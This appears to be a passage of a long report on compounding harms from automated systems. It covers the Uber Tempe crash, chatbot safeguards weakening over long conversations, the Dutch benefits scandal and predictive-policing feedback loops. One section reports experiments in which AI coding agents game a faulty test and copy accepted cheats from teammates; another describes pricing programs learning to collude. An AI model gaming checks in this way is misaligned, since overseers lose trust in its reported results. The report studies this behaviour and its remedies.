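The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when the British organisation Thatcham Research ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

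The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then introduced a simpler tablet for the logging, gave both jobs to one person and used the spare staff to run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's footage before the crash.

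Uber had reasons for all these decisions, and nearly every decision relied on the operator. Uber could tolerate a pause before braking, the loss of Volvo's system and software that misjudged pedestrians because the operator would step in. It then gave her more to do and hardly checked whether she was doing it. A reviewer examining the decisions one at a time could have approved each because the operator was still there.

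| Link in the chain | Kind | What could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded Herzberg's track when her label changed | Technical | Keeping the track |
| The software held back the brakes | Technical | Braking at once, even if only to soften the impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Technical and institutional | Separate radar frequencies and a rule for conflicting commands |
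| The operator was watching her phone | Human | Watching the road |
| Uber used one operator and rarely checked the recordings | Institutional | A second operator, or an alarm when the operator looks away |
| Arizona had no process for approving tests on safety grounds | Institutional | An expert review of Uber's plans before testing |

The evidence is strongest for Volvo's braking and for an attentive operator. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But that version contained several changes, so we can't tell from the simulation which of them were necessary. Nobody can test whether a second operator would have been looking at the road, or whether Arizona officials would have spotted the problem.

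The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency as a contributing factor. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails, and it increases as the system improves. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times.

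NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that the operator pleaded guilty in 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. But blaming her does little to show how to prevent similar crashes. Uber had already banned phones and dismissed nine people for using them, so another instruction to pay attention would probably have done little. After the crash, the company put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. By November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and Waymo's own analysis found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

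### Long conversations with chatbots

In Tempe, the last safeguard was a trained employee. In a private conversation with a chatbot, it may be the user, and a user in a mental health crisis is likely to have trouble noticing that the answers have gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026. At that scale, 0.15% is more than 1.35 million people.

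OpenAI warned that such rare signs are hard to count. In a group of 10,000 users with 7 real cases, a detector that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 7 people correctly and 100 wrongly. OpenAI's estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of these people would have been ill or in distress anyway.

The suspected chain starts with memory and a tendency to agree, both of which played a part in the GPT-4o update. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade, so that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product,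 so the admission is fairly strong evidence that the weakness exists, though it doesn't show how often the weakness has led to harm.

The human links in the chain are the user's state of mind and the decision to keep talking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and tells the chatbot that they can drive around the clock. The model may miss the danger and respond with playful curiosity, which could subtly reinforce the belief. The user might then return with a stronger version of the belief, which the memory feature could store and later answers could support. Meanwhile, the safeguards become less reliable as the conversation gets longer. If all this happens, each link makes the others more dangerous, and the harm can grow with every repetition.

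Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested parts of this account in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week study of 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with it. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round.

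Combining the links does not always make things worse, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with profiles and long conversations. Because it would be unethical to deliberately expose people in crisis to the full combination, researchers will probably have to keep studying the links separately, leaving some doubt about how they combine.

The lawsuits make much stronger claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

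Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, accusing it of a range of illegal activities. These suits should not count as eight independent pieces of evidence, because the states coordinated them, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

A California court has combined many of the private cases into one proceeding, which had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families don't yet know whether the company can be held legally responsible. The allegations are consistent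 with the suspected chain but have not yet established that it caused these deaths.

OpenAI has tried to break the chain through technical changes. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It then turned to risks that appear only across separate chats. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different if the person showed signs of suicidal intent in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the model uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

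In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI's update improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many unsafe answers remain. The summaries are still an interesting remedy because they carry information between conversations, much as ordinary memory does, but are meant to protect the user.

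Institutions influence whether anyone else finds out about a dangerous conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because it wanted to protect users' privacy. This choice was defensible, but it meant that a person in danger might be the only human who knew about the conversation.

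OpenAI has since introduced safety notifications for parents, and in February 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These features do roughly what the second operator did in Uber's cars. They help only people who have set them up, and someone who has withdrawn from friends and family may have nobody to name.

### When advice becomes a decision

Complacency explains why people stop watching a machine. Automation bias is a related problem in which people give too much weight to a machine's advice. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow a bad recommendation despite evidence against it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review which the NTSB cited, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

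An organisation's rules can produce the same result even when its staff have no such bias. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10 of every 100 honest applicants for a benefit. If staff can investigate and overrule the tool, they might catch 6 of the mistakes, so 4 honest people lose their money. If the rules require staff to act on every flag, all 10 lose it. The software is the same in both cases, and a person still formally makes the decision.

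Staff may be effectively bound by a tool's recommendations even when no formal rule requires them to follow it. They may have no time to investigate, or no information about why the tool flagged a case. Their managers may ask them to justify every disagreement with the tool but never an agreement, which makes disagreeing a risk to their careers. A reviewer can test how much freedom staff really have by giving them the same case file with different recommendations attached. If their decisions nearly always change with the recommendation, the recommendation is determining the outcome.

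### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros.

One technical link in the chain was a risk model that the administration introduced in 2013 to select applications for closer checks. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An official had to review each file that received a high score, so the score alone did not cancel anyone's benefit. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials were not told why the model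 had given an applicant a high score. They could look for problems in the file, but they could not check whether the model had a good reason to flag it.

Families could also lose their benefits without the model's involvement. In 2014, for example, the tax administration suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play", 2017) and found it disproportionately harsh. Officials had stopped the payments before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong.

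The recovery rules then turned small discrepancies into ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the administration treated them as entitled to nothing for that year.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can prove that they paid the provider €11,500, but not the last €500. A proportionate rule might reclaim only the unproven share of the benefit, 500 / 12,000 of €10,000, or about €417. The all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the full €10,000, about 24 times as much. If officials also decided that the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, the family could not get the usual repayment plan.

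Appeals should have corrected these decisions, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the administration's reading of the law for years, until October 2019, when it ruled that the law did leave room for proportionate recovery. In 2017 one of the administration's own senior lawyers had warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the case of the childminding agency and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow the advice.

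A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021.

A better model would have removed one source of discrimination and spared some parents an investigation. It would not have helped parents whom officials found by other routes, or those who had made a small mistake. A proportionate recovery rule would have limited the damage for all of these parents, even with the same model. An effective appeal would also have worked, but later and only for parents with the money and stamina to pursue it. In this case the institutional links mattered more than the technical one, and an audit of the model alone would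 not have covered them.

The case still involved a true interaction between the biased model and the all-or-nothing rule. A biased model is unfair even if a mistaken flag only means a few hours of paperwork for an honest family, but that harm is fairly easy to put right. If the flag also exposes the family to an all-or-nothing rule, they can lose their home.

### What happens when care workers use machine learning

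In the Dutch case and in Tempe, people relied on automation too much. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, January 2026) looked for mismatches between how a machine learning tool works and how care professionals do their jobs, and found that staff often use a tool too little.

To compile a list of eleven problems, the researchers began with fieldwork at an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a tool to help prevent falls among older people. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the lead researcher observed the work for more than 100 hours and held 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and administrators. The team then reviewed 22 published studies that had followed similar tools over time. Finally, it held five workshops in which 15 practitioners sorted the problems by when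 they were most likely to arise.

| Stage | Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | Data arrive in unexpected forms or units |
| | Poor environmental conditions | The workplace spoils the data |
| | Data restrictions | Law, ethics or policy limits access to useful data |
| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff know relevant facts that the tool lacks |
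| | Mismatched objectives | The tool predicts something other than what staff must decide |
| | Decision point disconnect | The output does not reach the person deciding |
| Taking action | Insufficient causal information | Staff use a prediction to work out what would help |
| | Value conflicts | The tool exposes disagreements about values |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | The tool changes how staff communicate |
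| | Limited understanding | Staff can't tell how the tool reaches its results |
| | Additional labour | The tool creates new work |

Testing the model alone would not reveal several of these failures. In one hospital, a tool for spotting deteriorating patients relied on a blood test for troponin, a protein that doctors use to detect heart damage. While introducing the tool, the hospital switched to a version of the test with a different sensitivity, so the same result no longer meant what it had in the model's training data. Elsewhere, a tool produced medical histories for doctors, but overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Doctors rarely saw the histories, so the tool could rarely improve their decisions, however good it was.

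Some child welfare tools predict whether a family will come to the authorities' attention again in the long term, while the case worker has to judge whether a child is in danger now. Staff then follow the tool in some cases and ignore it in others.

During the fieldwork, people looked at which facts had most influenced a prediction and tried to use them to work out which services to offer. But some facts that help predict a fall, such as a person's age, can't be changed.

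In seven of the eleven problems, Reinmund and colleagues describe staff as using the tool less or relying on it selectively. This can also lead to harm if a patient deteriorates while a correct warning goes unread. It suggests that reviewers should find out whether staff follow the tool, ignore it or alternate between the two, rather than assume automation bias, because the remedies differ. For example, urging staff to be more sceptical of a tool they already ignore would make the problem worse.

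Reinmund and colleagues also object to two common explanations for such problems. One is that designers do not understand the workplace, and the other is that the technology is limited. Both leave out what users do after the tool arrives.

Their own account describes three processes. During design, people with authority turn their priorities into features, so managers far from the patients may choose to predict long-term costs when front-line staff need help with immediate decisions. During use, rigid technology conflicts with variable work, as when the tool offers only statistical associations and staff need to know what to do. Staff also improvise, and may set aside a score because a patient looks ill, which is information the model doesn't have. Improvising can protect patients or endanger them, depending on whether the staff or the score is right.

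The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but it did not measure how often or how many people they harmed. Reinmund and colleagues interviewed people who built, managed or administered the service, not the older people who received it, and they call their account of the three processes provisional. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a new tool than as a way to predict its risks.

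A participant in the workshops described how the evaluation of a tool for eye specialists had set off a dispute about whether clinicians had the right to disagree with its advice. It is better to have this argument before a tool comes into use. Otherwise staff may learn how much freedom they have only when one of them overrules the tool and something goes wrong.

### How value chains split knowledge of a hazard

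At the hospital with the new blood test, the laboratory knew that the test had changed, and the tool's developers knew what input the model required. Only someone who knew both facts could have seen the hazard. Knowledge about AI products is often divided in this way, because many organisations help to make and run them.

*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) uses the term "value chain" for the networks that supply an AI system with resources, such as data, software, money, labour, energy and minerals, and receive what it produces. The paper distinguishes this from a supply chain, which runs in one direction and stops at the consumer. In a value chain, money, information and knowledge also flow back upstream. This model is more useful for safety because users and local staff are often the first to see a hazard, while the people who can fix it may be several companies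 away.

Attard-Frost and Widder reviewed 67 sources on the ethics of these chains. They chose the sources to represent a broad range of concerns, not to cover everything, so the review cannot show how common any problem is. They also point out that a gain in efficiency in one part of the chain can create a new risk in another, which applies whenever companies divide up the work. The company that makes the gain may never see the risk and may have no duty to look for it.

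Control is also divided between companies. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) gives the example of a company that sells a consumer device with a language model inside. The company may control the record of users' conversations, which it can use for further training, while the model's developer controls the methods that shape the model's behaviour. The finished product's behaviour depends on both the record and the methods, so neither company fully controls it.

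Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model. The developer's tests show that the model's safeguards weaken after several hundred messages, but it assumes most customers build apps for short tasks. The start-up knows its users talk for hours every night, but assumes the safeguards work equally well throughout. Each company could honestly report that it had found no serious hazard. They would discover the problem only if the developer published its results for long conversations or asked its customers how long their users talk.

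Uber and Volvo exchanged the relevant facts, but this was not enough. Both knew that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brake unit could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo solved the compatibility problem by enabling Uber to switch off Volvo's safety system during automated driving. But Uber's software lacked some of the capabilities of Volvo's system, and Uber was responsible for the testing programme in which that gap mattered.

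After Herzberg's death, Uber and Volvo worked on the problem together. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed when each system should take priority. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

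## How harms feed back, spread between systems and accumulate

The Tempe crash was over in seconds, and investigators could trace the chain of events from the radar to the collision. Other harms take months or years to develop, because a system's actions change the data, people or other systems it later interacts with. A reviewer who checks patrol maps or chatbot replies one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

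Many of these harms involve a feedback loop, in which an effect changes its own cause. Some loops dampen a change, as a thermostat does, and others reinforce it.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely so that police can patrol there. The best-known product, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime raises the predicted risk at its location and the effect then fades. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), this works better for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and record a tremor wherever it happens, whereas police are more likely to discover crime where they patrol.

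If predictive policing software learns from the crimes that police discover, it may send police back to the places where they found them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used an urn of coloured balls as a model to work out when this happens.

Suppose a city has recorded 60 crimes in one district and 40 in another. An urn holds 60 red balls for the first district and 40 black balls for the second. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the city's only patrol to the matching district. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

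In the model, a patrol discovers crime at the true rate of the district it visits, patrolling does not change this rate, and the records contain only counts. Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

If crime is equally common in both districts, each should get half the patrols. But the next record has a 60% chance of coming from the first district, because 60% of patrols go there. After that record, the first district's expected share of the records is 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6, the same as before. This holds after every later record, so its expected share of patrols stays at 60% however much data the city collects.

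Individual runs vary around this average. The long-run share follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution, so about 95% of runs end up between 50% and 70%. If the city had started with only 6 and 4 records, the range would be roughly 30% to 86%, so a few chance discoveries early on could set the pattern permanently.

If the two districts have equal crime, the loop preserves the initial error on average, but unequal crime makes the outcome worse. Suppose patrols discover a crime on 11% of visits to the first district and 10% of visits to the second, so the first should get 11/21, or about 52%, of the patrols. With 60% of the patrols, it produces 0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10), or about 62%, of the new records, which raises its share. With 90% of the patrols, it would produce nearly 91%. The first district's share of patrols therefore drifts towards 100%, even though the second has almost as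 much crime.

The drift can be extremely slow, though. If the second district had the 11% rate instead, it would eventually dominate, but a rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that the two districts would draw level only after about 6,900 records, which would take about 65,000 patrols. Reviewers need to know how fast a loop runs as well as where it leads.

The rule for sending patrols greatly affects this feedback. *FairSense* (2025), a method for analysing the long-term fairness of machine learning systems, includes a policing example in which the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime get more police. If the two-district city always patrolled the district with more records, the first district would get every patrol from day one and the second would stay at 40 records for ever, even if both had equal crime.

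Ensign and colleagues' correction records each crime a patrol discovers with a probability equal to the other district's current share of the urn. When the shares are 60% and 40%, it keeps 40% of the discoveries from the first district and 60% of those from the second. Each district's daily chance of a new record is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times the district's crime rate, so extra patrols no longer produce extra records. With equal crime, another 900 records would bring the first district's expected share down from 60% to 51%. The correction changes only the data going into the software, so a police department could apply it without knowing how the software works. Adding crimes that residents report also weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

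Computer scientists call predictions performative when using them changes the data that they are supposed to predict. The performative risk of a model is its expected error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for the size of its error on a case Z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution D. An accuracy check can mislead because using the model can change the cases it is checked against. If a city sends every patrol to the first district, for example, every new record comes from there, just as the software predicted.

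### Evidence from real and simulated cities

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) reply that most such software learns from crimes the public reports, like burglary, not from arrests. They analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

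The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days. But police made more arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days: 61 against 33 in one division, 57 against 34 in another and 208 against 102 in the third. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly in any division.

More arrests in the predicted boxes are just what an arrest-fed loop would need to get started. The Los Angeles software never received the arrest data, so that loop could not close. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be justified if a department uses arrests instead. Their trial also could not have detected a slow loop, because the two kinds of day came in random order and any change in the crime records would have affected both maps. (Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the main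 2015 study of the trial. Several authors of that study held a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.)

The urn model leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime, which would weaken the feedback loop. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% at average patrol time with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a difference between them. The R Street Institute describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime. It would therefore be unwise to rely on prevention to correct the records.

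Data on reported crimes is also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims rarely report crime got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their actual crime rate. In another earlier study, researchers ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random, and hot spots formed only when the software learned from its own patrols. This comparison is a useful counterfactual test, but Semsar and colleagues point out that the simulated police visited only the ten top-ranked areas, which could create hot spots by itself.

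One study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compared predictive policing with ordinary hot spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was high. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the extra police went to White neighbourhoods, whereas a well-known simulation of drug policing in Oakland had sent them to minority and low-income areas. A police department that went back from predictive to hot spots policing could therefore still have a feedback loop, and results from one city don't reliably show who would be harmed in another.

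### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

When AI agents work in teams, one agent's output becomes another's input, and bad habits can travel with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. (Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.)

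Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the faulty test and returning the answer it expected, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

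Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody seems to have planted these cheats, so part of the gap may arise because some problems make every agent more likely to cheat. Vaid ruled this out in other experiments by planting a cheat in only some of the records. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

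The 44% of agents who cheated with no example in view probably did so because one sentence in their instructions said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence.

Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer let through 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the record also shows agents how to cheat. Both explanations fit, because the label changed the copying rate but most agents in the labelling experiments copied even a rejected cheat.

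Vaid tested how far cheating spreads from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

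Exposure to an accepted cheat could also affect later work. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

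Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%, but their timing mattered. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the same warning about a cheat that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, to give warnings time to arrive. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

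The experiments are strong evidence that a shared record and an unreliable check can combine to spread cheating. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model.

### Markets and public agencies

In a December 2025 study, Darius and colleagues consider what might happen if interacting agents ran parts of the economy and the state. They list 17 systemic risks, meaning risks of serious damage to a whole system or to society. They drew these risks from earlier research and two scenarios, one about electricity trading and one about welfare.

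In the electricity scenario, a favourable forecast leads several trading programs to buy. The price rises slightly, other programs treat the rise as a trend and buy too, and industry news reports the trend, which leads to more buying. Each program follows a sensible rule, but the price stops reflecting the cost of generating electricity and may then collapse.

Pricing programs could also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. For example, one program might try a small increase. If a competitor's program earns more by matching the increase than by undercutting it, the increase pays off for both, and both can learn to keep prices high. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of electric-car charging stations that produced moderate collusion of this kind. They also cite the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to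 landlords. But that case concerns competitors who allegedly shared confidential data through one supplier, so it is weak evidence that independent programs would learn to collude.

The welfare scenario begins with one agency's program wrongly marking a citizen as high risk, as happened to families in the Dutch benefits scandal. Programs at other agencies use the mark as an input and produce similar marks, which an official could mistake for independent confirmation. Citizens who expect trouble stop applying for help. The system then counts the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the government cuts the budget. This loop removes evidence of the harm, because the people worst affected disappear from the data.

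Darius and colleagues call their work exploratory and leave prevention to later research. The scenarios show which connections a reviewer should look for, but not how likely any of these outcomes is.

### Harms that build up slowly

A single bad example often changed what Vaid's agents did, but other harms may come from hundreds of acceptable replies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may keep confirming the same account and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it harder to consider alternatives.

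Li and colleagues argue that safety work neglects such harms partly because they are hard to see. A gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no record as clear as the text of a dangerous answer, which a reviewer can inspect. Such harms are also hard to attribute to a chatbot. Loneliness, for example, can lead people to use one as well as result from using it.

Measuring harm is difficult because researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and because averages can hide the people who get worse. If 20 of 100 users lose 5 points on a well-being scale, 20 gain 5 points and the rest stay the same, the average change is zero.

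Whether small effects add up also depends on how long they last. Suppose a daily conversation lowers someone's trust in friends by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. If half of the accumulated effect fades before the next day's conversation, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If only 1% fades, the total climbs towards 10 points. A test of one conversation would give the same result in both cases, so a reviewer who suspects a slow harm has to measure how quickly the effect wears off.

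Research on social media supports parts of this argument. In studies that Li and colleagues review, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. This is evidence about what people post, not how angry they feel. Other research found that like-minded users cluster together and that information spreads selectively among them, but this doesn't show that the clusters radicalise their members. Among adolescents, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and close to zero for the rest, but this doesn't establish that social media caused the differences in well-being.

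The obvious remedy may not work either, since one experiment found that exposure to opposing views can increase political polarisation.

The evidence on chatbots is thinner and mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. Another study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness after use. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the types of chatbot and conversation participants were assigned had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, according to the trial's updated report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no study has demonstrated the full loop they fear, in which flattery encourages people to disclose more and the chatbot then uses the disclosures to manipulate them.

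They still make a good case for studying sustained use before selling a product as a companion or personal adviser. But to detect a pattern that develops slowly, a company may have to keep long records of intimate conversations, which could itself harm users. Li and colleagues therefore want companies that do such monitoring to collect little data, keep it briefly and ask for consent.

### Do rules fail because people adapt to them?

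Rules can also set off feedback, because companies change their behaviour in response. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that sort AI systems by risk level and control the riskier ones more strictly. In Paz's view, these laws are based on a linear view of cause and effect, in which a control reduces a system's risk and little else changes. But when companies adapt, harm can move or become less visible even as compliance improves. Paz thinks better risk assessments cannot solve this problem.

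The main example is a hypothetical law that requires bias audits for high-risk hiring systems. A company replaces its single system with a filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, each of which falls below the legal threshold. Each part complies with the law, but together they still discriminate. Small competitors can't afford this arrangement and leave the market.

The scenario is plausible, and Dwork and Ilvento's proof that fair parts can form an unfair whole supports one step of it. But Paz offers no data and names no company that has done this, despite saying that people have observed the pattern repeatedly. The argument is also hard to test, because if audits find less discrimination after a law takes effect, Paz could reply that the discrimination has moved elsewhere. To test it properly, researchers would have to specify in advance where the discrimination should reappear.

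Researchers have had more success with some other feedback effects than Paz's argument would suggest.

| Feedback effect | Predicted | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol records attract more patrols | By proof and simulation | In simulations; the Los Angeles trial did not test for a loop over time | In the urn model |
| AI agents copy accepted cheats | In preregistered experiments | Yes, in those experiments | Partly, by early warnings |
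| Trading programs herd or collude | In scenarios | Collusion in a simulation | Not by Darius and colleagues, who leave out prevention |
| Chatbots gradually change their users | As a hypothesis | Some effects over weeks, but not the full loop | Not yet |
| Companies restructure to avoid AI rules | In Paz's scenario | No data from Paz | No data from Paz |

The policing feedback loop is non-linear, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict it and suggest a remedy. Paz is right that a risk category alone would miss it, because the same software can be safe with one source of data and unsafe with another. But that is a reason to assess the software together with its data and how police use it, which a risk-based law could require.

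Vaid's comparison of agents with and without the sentence about acceptance comes closest to measuring Paz's mechanism. Telling agents what the check rewarded made them much more likely to satisfy the check and break the rule. The result suggests looking for the gap between what a rule is for and what its test measures, although companies may respond differently because they also have lawyers, competitors and a reputation to consider. In Paz's hiring example, a regulator could narrow the gap by comparing the outcomes of equally qualified applicants from different groups across the whole process. Splitting the software into smaller parts would not change that comparison.

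## Why reviews and tests miss combinations

A regulator who compares outcomes across a whole hiring process doesn't need to know which parts of it combined to cause a bad result. In most testing, by contrast, a tester chooses some settings, runs the product and looks at what happens, but there are usually far too many combinations of settings to try them all.

A product with twenty features that can each be on or off has 2^20, or 1,048,576, configurations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. With ten more features, it would take about 2,000 years. Engineers call this growth combinatorial explosion.
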